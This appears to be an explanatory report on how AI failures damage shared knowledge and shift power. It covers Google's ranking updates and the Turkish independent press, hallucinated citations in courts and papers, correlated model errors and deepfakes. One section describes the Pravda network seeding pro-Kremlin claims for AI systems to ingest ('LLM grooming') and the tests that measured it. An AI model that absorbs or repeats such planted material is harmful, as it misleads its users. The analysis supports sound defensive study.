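# How AI failures damage shared knowledge and shift power, and how such harms can be detected and recorded

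## What makes a harm from an AI failure systemic

An AI failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm. The system may break down, someone may abuse it, or it may run as intended and hurt people its makers never considered. Most accounts of such failures focus on the people directly involved, such as the passenger in a crashed car or the applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejected. A harm is systemic when it damages something a whole society uses, such as its news supply, elections or markets. Systemic harm often becomes visible only when someone adds up many small effects, and many of the people who bear it never interacted with the system. It can make it harder for a society to tell what is true, including how dangerous AI is, and it can shift power between citizens, companies and governments.

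*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study that matches AI incidents against the risks companies report to investors, compares two incidents from November 2024 that differ in whom they affected. One was a message in which Gemini, Google's chatbot, told a student to die. The other was a drop of 60 to 80 percent in visits that independent news sites in Turkey reportedly suffered after Google altered how its search engine ranks pages. The "AI actor", meaning the organisation that provides or deploys the system, is Google's parent company, Alphabet, in both cases. The "AI subjects", those whom the system affects, are a single student in the first case and a group of news businesses in the second. The second incident also affects the outlets' readers, most of whom would never notice that an article had failed to appear on their phones.

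### The Turkish media case

The figure of 60 to 80 percent comes from a social media post of 15 November 2024, in which the journalist Bahadır Özgür wrote that Google's changes had cut readership by that much, with a similar fall in revenue. Duvar English reported his claim, along with complaints from other editors, in *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash*. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey* says Özgür worked for the news site Gazete Duvar. Duvar English was that site's English edition, so both the figure and this report of it came from an affected party.

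Later figures are more specific and somewhat lower. *Turkey*, a statement by the press freedom group International Press Institute, gives data from two outlets. The daily BirGün lost 60 percent of its traffic on average during the updates of late 2024 and early 2025. It lost nearly 98 percent of the visitors who came through Google News and Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles. The news site T24 lost 33 percent of its users and 42 percent of its page views after the October 2024 updates, then 35 and 47 percent after those of February 2025. A T24 editor had put the loss at 80 percent in November. The figures probably differ because they are percentages of different totals, since a site can lose nearly everyone who arrives from Discover and still keep the readers who type in its address.

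In *An open letter to protest Google's ‘destructive’ algorithm for independent news outlets*, printed by Duvar English, nine outlets date the first fall to October 2024, when it lasted about a month, and the second to the end of January 2025. Gazete Duvar announced its closure on 12 March 2025. Hayatsever and Erkoyun (2025) reported in *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* that the outlet blamed both inflation and revenue lost through Google's changes.

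A fall in traffic hurts these outlets more than it would hurt most websites. Private companies in Turkey hesitate to advertise with them, so they depend on advertising income from Google. The state's Press Advertising Agency also distributes public advertisements, and its top category requires 250,000 unique visitors and 750,000 page views a day. BirGün told the International Press Institute that it no longer met those numbers, so the same drop in visitors cost it income from both sources. Hayatsever and Erkoyun cite a Reporters Without Borders estimate that some 90 percent of Turkish media are under government influence, so the losses fell on the small part of the press that is not.

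Google had issued no statement when the story broke. In March 2025 a spokesperson told Reuters that the changes did not target individual websites and that the company would never manipulate results to favour or disadvantage a viewpoint. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish lawmakers slam Google over declining traffic to independent news sites* describes a parliamentary committee session that Google representatives attended two months later. Johannes Müller, a spokesperson for Google Search, said that the company had made nearly 5,000 updates in 2024 and that they were not specific to any country. Google's lawyer, Gönenç Gürkaynak, acknowledged that algorithm changes can cause swings that disproportionately affect certain publishers. Google denied targeting particular sites or viewpoints but did not deny the publishers' losses.

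There is good evidence that several independent outlets lost a large share of their readers around the time of Google's updates, although the numbers come from the outlets themselves. The Reuters Institute's *Turkey* (2026), part of a yearly survey of news use, says only that the updates "were associated with" reductions of up to 80 percent.

The charge that Google singled these outlets out is much weaker. Bianet's *Turkey's independent media protest Google over 'algorithmic censorship'* describes a test with a Google News account that followed the protesting outlets. The app's main sections showed articles from state and conglomerate media but none from those outlets. Bianet also published traffic estimates for February 2025. Hürriyet, a paper whose owner has close business ties with the government, drew 53.2 million visitors from search and 26.4 million directly, while T24 drew 4.8 million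 from search and 6.8 million directly. These figures cover a single month, so they can't show whether traffic changed after the updates, and a tilt towards such papers existed before them. Yetkin Report's *'Google directing news traffic to Turkish pro-gov't media'* (2021) cites an earlier finding that pro-government media held 90.6 percent of the top slots in Google's busiest news searches.

Testimony also suggests that the damage was not confined to one political side. In the official minutes of the hearing, TBMM's *Dijital Mecralar Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the committee's chair describes falling numbers at both opposition sites and sites close to the government. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action*, offers a rival explanation, that the update targeted pages stuffed with keywords to climb the rankings, a practice it calls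 rampant among Turkish news portals. The paper is a sister title of Hürriyet, so it has its own interest in the dispute. Traffic data for both groups of outlets from before and after each update would do much to settle the matter.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Whether the Turkish case counts as an "AI incident" depends on the definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the two wordings that matter most for public records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. It lists four kinds of harm:

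- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, includes "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. It therefore covers near misses, where harm almost happened, and an allegation is enough for inclusion.

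Suppose an election office's chatbot tends to get polling dates wrong. While only testers see the errors, the flaw is a hazard. If an official catches a wrong date minutes before the office sends it out, that is a near miss. If voters act on a wrong date, that is an incident.

These definitions fit a harm such as a crash, which has a time, a place and a victim. They fit less well with a slow loss of independent news, which has none of these in any exact sense. Sidhu and colleagues' open problems include how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread over many people. The database's definition also mentions people, property and the environment but not institutions. The OECD's list is easier to apply to systemic harms because it includes "communities" and human rights.

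A case can drop out of a record of AI incidents because its harm is spread widely, even when that harm fits the record's own definition. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to group and label news articles, and carries a notice that the results do not represent the OECD's official views. Its *Google AI Overviews decimate independent website traffic* (2025) gathers articles on websites that lost visitors after Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results. The software labelled most of these articles as reports of an incident. But it gave an article in the same group, about Google and the Turkish press, the lesser label "Complementary Information", partly on the ground that the harm was "indirect and systemic". That label is hard to defend, because the OECD's own definition includes indirect harm.

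### Where harm arises and what it damages

Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators look for harm at three layers. The first is capability, or what the system produces when someone tests it by itself. The second is human interaction, which covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe a wrong answer and act on it. The third is the system's effect on the society and institutions around it. A false medical claim can reach all three layers if a model produces it, a reader trusts it, and after enough repetitions it appears in the sources that other people use to check their facts. Tests at the first layer measure how often the model errs but provide little information about the other two layers.

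The layers describe where a harm arises. Renee Shelby and colleagues, also in 2023, supplied a vocabulary for what it damages. They distinguished harms such as demeaning portrayals of a group or unfair denial of a loan from "social system harms", which affect society at large. This broad category includes cultural, economic and environmental damage. Allmendinger and colleagues use a narrower version that covers damage to the information supply, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

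Their data show that the two classifications overlap only partly. Among the incidents they matched to company filings, 169 were social system harms in the narrow sense. Of these, 103 arose at the systemic layer. The other 66 arose mostly or wholly at the two layers below it, so a defect inside one model can damage the information supply. The systemic layer held 315 incidents in all, and about two thirds of them were other kinds of harm, so a society-wide effect can leave knowledge and power largely unaffected.

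The layer is also harder to judge than the type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.73 to 0.80 for the layer.

Social system harms fall on the public at large, so they rarely give any one person a claim against the company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is probably why company filings almost never mention them. The Turkish case is a partial exception. The outlets are identifiable, and one of them, Halk TV, announced legal action in March 2025, but the outlets' readers have no comparable claim.

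### Shared knowledge and power as things to observe

"Collective epistemics" means the sources, institutions and habits by which a society forms and corrects its beliefs. It is close to "epistemic security", the term Elizabeth Seger and colleagues used in a 2020 report for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. Splitting the idea into these processes makes it measurable. A researcher can count the newsrooms that still employ reporters, track the share of readers who reach each one, time how long a false claim survives after its correction, or compare what people believe about a danger with how often it occurs. In Turkey, the updates first disrupted distribution, and the damage reached production when Gazete Duvar closed.

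Surveys of trust alone are an unreliable measure of collective epistemics, because they don't show whether people trust the more reliable sources. The Reuters Institute found that 28 percent of its Turkish respondents trusted the news overall in 2026, five points fewer than a year earlier. It also found lower trust in some pro-government outlets than in opposition-leaning broadcasters. If people stop trusting a source that misleads them, their collective epistemics have improved, even though measured trust has fallen.

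The distribution of power also has observable parts: who can make decisions that bind or affect others, who can contest those decisions, and how hard it is to do so. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye says could intervene amid woes over Google algorithm updates* (2024) reports that, according to Turkey's transport minister, Google's global team made the change and the company's Turkish office did not know about it. The outlets wrote that they could not establish steady contact with the company. The parliamentary hearing took place about seven months after traffic first fell, and Müller told the committee that later adjustments might not restore a site's earlier position.

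A more recent decision is an example of a change in the other direction. On 2 November 2026 the Turkish Competition Authority announced an investigation into Google's AI-written search summaries, a separate matter from the 2024 updates. An accompanying interim order requires Google to let news publishers decide about the use of their content in AI answers without losing visibility in ordinary search (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). If the order works, publishers will have a choice they lacked before. Whether it will work is uncertain, because the announcement sets no deadline or technical method.

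### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that people tend to divide the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and misuse, where someone uses a system to cause harm. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on the person or machine that took it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which arises from how AI changes the environment in which people and organisations act, and how that environment shapes AI in turn. They compared it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

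The losses in the Turkish case could have been an accident, misuse or a structural effect. They were an accident if Google's software mistook journalism for keyword-stuffed filler. They were misuse if someone tuned the rankings against the opposition press, as one opposition politician suggested with the phrase "covert censorship". They were structural if the update worked as Google intended worldwide, but harmed a group of poor and politically exposed newsrooms because they depended on one company for their readers. The published evidence gives little support to misuse, and it is not enough to distinguish an accident from a structural effect, because only Google knows what the update was meant to demote and how often it made mistakes.

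Readers who no longer see BirGün's articles are equally worse off whichever explanation is correct, but the remedies differ. Engineers can repair a faulty classifier, and a court can punish deliberate suppression. Dependence on a single distributor needs a different remedy, such as new rules on the distributor's obligations to publishers or other ways to reach readers.

AI-written search summaries are a clearer example of harm without malfunction. Hürriyet Daily News explains in *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries* that people find what they want in the summary and do not visit the site that published it. The better the summary, the less reason they have to click. The reader saves a little time, but the publisher loses a visit and some of the money that pays for the reporting later summaries will draw on. Google disputes that its summaries explain the losses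 publishers report. If they do, fixing errors in the summaries would not help, and an investigator who looks only for a malfunction or a culprit will find neither.

### Direct damage and damage through reaction

A failure can harm shared knowledge or shift power in two ways. In the first, the failure itself does the damage. For example, a news site loses visitors and income, its newsroom closes, and the public has one fewer source, whether or not anyone learns why.

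In the second route, the damage comes from how people react when they hear of the failure. The message to the student reached one person, but a news story about it can change how millions judge chatbots, for better or worse, depending on how typical the event was. Governments and companies also react, and their responses can outlast the failure. Within two weeks of Özgür's post, Turkey's transport minister said that the state might act against Google through its telecommunications and competition authorities. The outlets had also asked for state help. But by one count that the Stockholm Center for Freedom cites, the state had sent Google 18,900 requests to remove content over ten years, and any new control it gains over search rankings would also give it control over what the independent press can show its readers.

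## How AI errors spread through shared sources of knowledge

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. A hallucination may mislead only the person who asked. But if that person copies it into a court filing, a scientific paper or a news article, later readers see it under the name of someone they have reason to trust. Search engines then index the document, other people cite it, and developers may collect it to train later models. Somebody could stop the error at each of these steps, and researchers have measured how often people do so at several of them.

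### From the model to the reader

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real audiences. Journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether the chatbot added opinions, and whether it separated opinion from fact.

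Of 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and included missing sources and links that did not support the claim. Accuracy problems came next, at 20 percent. The accuracy figure better indicates how much false information reached readers, since a true answer can have a bad link. Sourcing problems still matter because they make answers harder to check.

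The raters worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots summarised, and broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers. Each question began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The study had no comparison group of people who used an ordinary search for the same questions, so it can't show whether chatbots left anyone worse informed than they would otherwise have been.

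The numbers are also old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent a few months later, and developers have since replaced the models several times. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the October 2025 results. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for current models.

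A chatbot could stop an error at this step by declining to answer, but the four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Readers could also check the source, but few seem to do so. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in a news-industry trade publication, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU also cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

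### From the reader to the public record

An AI error spreads further when the person who received it publishes it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by cause. It found that false material reached a court only when a model invented something and a person filed it without checking.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

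Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that find or imply that a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By late November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases became less frequent during 2026, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts.

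The fall is probably real, but the latest figure exaggerates it because the fourth quarter was little more than half over, and rulings take time to follow filings and to reach the database. The database also can't include invented cases that nobody noticed.

Courts have an unusual defence against this kind of error because the opposing side has a reason to look for it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools that compare citations with actual court records. She notes that most known cases involve people without a lawyer, who are less likely to know that such tools exist. Software that searches real legal documents before answering can still make these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this type hallucinated 17 to 33 percent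 of the time. Those tools ran on earlier models.

News sites have no opposing counsel to check their claims. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. The site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. An editor could have caught each one by checking the EFF's staff page, but sites that use AI to avoid paying journalists may not have an editor to do that.

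### From one paper to the next

Scientific papers offer the best measurements of this spread, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint servers, where researchers post work before journal review. The team looked up each title in two large scholarly indexes, set aside items such as web pages, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

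A search like this always misses some genuine titles because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. The failure rate was steady until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and then it climbed. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91 percent on SSRN (social science and law). If those trends held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

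Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues counted far fewer invented references in their audit of PubMed Central, published in The Lancet in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for the same archive in August 2025 alone.

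*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares these two audits, and most of the gap between their figures probably comes from what each team counted. Topaz's team used a series of filters to exclude honest mistakes and counted only the references that remained, so they will have missed some invented ones. Zhao and colleagues did not judge references individually, so their figure includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, although they consider it a lower bound. Both audits show a steep rise, but the true level is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

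Smaller studies, which check suspect references by hand, show why software alone shouldn't be trusted. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, confirmed 30 of 464 suspect references as invented. The count at the field's main conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

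Studies differ on whether a few careless authors account for most invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which a small share of the references was invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited 50 survey papers about AI and found that four of them contained all 13 invented references. That sample is too small to overturn the larger study's result. In one extreme case, Topaz described a medical paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

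Scientific publishing has three points at which someone might catch an invented reference, and all of them leak:

- Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references get through, though moderators do not set out to audit reference lists.
- Journal editors and reviewers examine papers before publication. The same team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.
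- Journals can correct a paper afterwards. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

Publishers can remedy this type of error simply by checking every reference against a database before accepting a paper. Topaz's team recommends doing this and also searching papers already in print, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

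A claim with an invented reference may still be true, since the author may only have been careless about the source, but readers can't check the claim against that source. Zhao and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't contain. A database lookup won't reveal this error. They think it is more common than invented references, but nobody has a reliable way to count it.

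### Back into search results and training data

Google Scholar lists works it has found only in other publications' reference lists, so an invented article can get its own entry when several papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A careful researcher who searches for a suspicious title may find the entry and conclude that the article is real.

Auditors can be misled in the same way. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. Under that rule, an invented reference is no longer counted as fake once enough papers have copied it. Topaz says other papers are already citing some of the invented references his team found.

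Chatbots that search the web can pick up an error as soon as a search engine indexes it. Errors spread more slowly through training. Zhao and colleagues argue that models will learn today's invented references because developers train them on the open archives that contain those references, but they did not measure this.

One documented case shows an error passing through training data, although it began with a scanner rather than an AI system. Aaron Snoswell and colleagues described it in The Conversation in 2025. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns and produced "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. A translation error later put the same phrase into a few Iranian papers. When Snoswell's team had several models continue passages from the original papers, older models did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and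 later models often did. By then it had appeared in about 22 papers. The researchers thought the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use. Outsiders can't remove the phrase from models that have learned it.

Researchers disagree about how much the loop degrades models in general. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare facts first and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add the new material to it, which is closer to what developers do. Neither experiment tracked a particular false claim, and a model that performs very well overall can still repeat one that appears on many web pages.

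Developers have the best chance of breaking the loop. They can filter training data, give more weight to sources with editors, and remove retracted papers. The last step works only if journals retract faulty papers, which so far they rarely do.

### The Pravda network

Some people try to put errors into the loop on purpose. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 280 sites and links them to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Few people visit the sites, which led the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, to suggest in early 2025 that they were really aimed at the software that gathers text for AI systems. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming".

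The most often quoted figure about the network comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33 percent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no real answer in 18 percent. In 56 answers they linked to the network's own articles.

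Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged this result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They objected that NewsGuard had not released its prompts, that two thirds of the prompts invited a false answer, and that NewsGuard had counted some answers that warned the user about the claim. In their own test of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often to cast doubt on them. The references clustered on obscure topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Researchers call such a gap a data void, where a search returns whatever material exists.

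The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard tested how chatbots respond when a user raises a known Kremlin falsehood, sometimes with bad intent. It also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits if they worry about the problem. Alyukov and colleagues came closer to what a curious user would see, but they tested fewer chatbots and chose their own topics. The share of ordinary conversations that contain Russian disinformation must be far lower than either percentage, since most people ask about other things.

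The evidence that the network has changed what models learn in training is weaker still. A link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it in a live search. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to get the same claims from models with search switched off, and rule out that the models learned them from the many other sites that carry Kremlin claims.

The distinction affects the remedy. A company can quickly block a list of websites from its search results, but it can't easily remove a claim from a trained model. Filling a data void requires reliable reporting on the neglected topic. Blocking by name has also been incomplete, even for sanctioned state outlets, which are much easier to identify than a shifting group of anonymous sites. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were citing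 one such outlet. Two months later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings by Reporters Without Borders.

Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors discovered the Pravda network, not AI companies studying their own usage data. Gomez and colleagues doubt that even pooling all the companies' data would have exposed it.

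### Why shared errors are worse than separate ones

Suppose 100 people look up the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they use 100 unrelated sources, about 20 of them will be wrong. The majority is almost certain to be correct, and anyone who compares answers will notice the disagreement. If all 100 ask the same chatbot and it gives everyone the same answer, the average number of wrong people is still 20, but there is now a 20 percent chance that everyone is wrong. If that happens, comparing answers gives them no reason to check, because they all agree.

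Most real cases fall between these extremes, and statisticians have a formula for them. Take n sources that each estimate some number, such as the deaths in an earthquake, with errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth) is the variance of one source divided by n. If the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n - 1)r. The effective number of independent sources is therefore

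n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

With 100 sources and r = 0.3, the fraction is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, so the 100 sources provide only slightly more evidence than three independent ones.

| Average correlation (r) | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent sources never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between the sources' errors. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in practice, means that any number of sources is worth at most 20 independent ones. The formula is also optimistic because it covers only errors that vary in direction. A bias that every source shares stays in the average no matter how many people contribute. The same applies when a company deliberately changes its chatbot's answers,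 because the change reaches all users together.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made this mistake on a small scale. They supported the cases ChatGPT had cited with copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written, so the copies were not independent evidence that the cases existed.

Using several different chatbots helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option test would agree a third of the time. The 60 percent is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't be used as r in the formula. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger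 and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Invented references are an exception, since different models seldom invent the same one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4 to 56.8 percent, depending on the model, but when three or more models named the same work, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. The likely reason is that a model can invent a title in countless ways, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Comparing models is therefore a useful check on references while the models work from memory.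 It becomes less useful once an invented title has an entry in Google Scholar, because every chatbot that searches there can find it.

### Does demand limit the damage?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a 2023 essay, *Misinformation Reloaded?*, that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They noted that the internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, and that most people saw very little of it. A small group of committed partisans consumed most of it, because they wanted it. If demand limits consumption, most of the additional falsehoods AI produces will go unread. They also argued that improvements in quality and targeting would make little difference, because propagandists could already produce convincing fakes, and a message tailored to one person still has to reach that person and change their mind, which political messages rarely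 do.

The Pravda network fits this argument well as far as human readers go, because it publishes enormous amounts and attracts almost no visitors. The argument works less well when people who want true information are given something false. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish political blog, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The prosecutor was presumably looking for real law.

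The scientists with invented references and the people who asked a chatbot about the Myanmar earthquake were in the same position. In such cases, the taste for falsehood that Simon and colleagues describe does not affect the outcome. Distribution is also little obstacle, because the tool delivers the error to someone waiting for an answer. The harm is limited by how often the tool is wrong, how many people use it, and whether anyone checks its answers.

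The court figures and the BBC's repeat test suggest improvement, but invented references in medical papers were still rising in early 2026. Papers take months to appear, so some of that rise may reflect older models. According to Reuters Institute figures cited by Advanced Television, 10 percent of people surveyed in 2026 used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

Simon and colleagues have a stronger case about beliefs. All of these studies count false answers or false documents, and none measured how many people came to believe something false as a result. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning people to look up the same questions with a chatbot or an ordinary search, then testing what they believe a week later. The questions would have to include some on which the chatbots are known to fail, since an average over easy questions would hide the errors that many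 users share.

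## How incidents change what people trust

Trust in a source is useful when it matches how reliable the source is. AI failures can cause a mismatch in three ways. People may believe false material, such as a fabricated video. They may disbelieve true material because they know such fabrications exist. Or they may rely on an AI system's judgment on questions where it isn't reliable enough. Reducing one of these errors can worsen another. A campaign that teaches people to doubt what they see may protect them from fakes, but it also helps a politician dismiss a real recording.

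### Fakes that work on people who doubt them

People are poor at recognising AI-made material. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged whether an item came from an AI 58.4 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Participants more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

Recognising a fake doesn't fully protect the viewer. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments with a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, in which someone appeared to admit guilt. The video made viewers more likely to think the person guilty, even when a warning about that video had convinced them it was fake. In *Beyond Credibility*, 802 participants rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility but still thought less of the politician afterwards. Studies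 that measure only whether people were fooled will therefore understate the damage.

Outside the laboratory, people often judge a recording by who shared it and ignore the technical clues. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to a cloned recording from Sudan's civil war, in which the army's commander seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments on one post, 82.1 percent expressed distrust and 9.4 percent trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37 percent concerned the person who posted the recording. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and argued that the orders in it were justified.

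### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They argue that false claims of fakery become more persuasive as the public learns how realistic deepfakes are, according to an essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much is at stake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a minister took a bribe. If he did, genuine footage appears half the time. If he did not, fake footage appears 1 percent of the time. After seeing footage, the viewer's belief should be

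(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.25 / 0.255 = 0.98

If fake footage appears 20 percent of the time when the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.25 / 0.35, or 0.71. The footage was 50 times as likely to appear if the claim was true, and now it is only 2.5 times as likely. The effect is largest for claims that seemed improbable to begin with:

| Belief before the footage | Belief after, if fakes appear 1% of the time | Belief after, if fakes appear 20% of the time |
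|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

A minister with a good reputation therefore stands to gain the most when fakes are common. Footage that would once have convinced most of his admirers that he was guilty now leaves them thinking he is probably innocent.

A viewer who ends at 0.71 has made no mistake if fakes really do appear 20 percent of the time. She has lost information, and only better ways of authenticating footage can restore it. But if fakes appear 1 percent of the time and alarming news stories have led her to assume 20 percent, she is wrong to doubt, and learning the true rate would help her. More evidence helps in both cases. With fakes at 20 percent, a second recording from an independent source raises her belief from 0.71 to 0.86. A second clip from the same anonymous account would not, because one forger could have made both.

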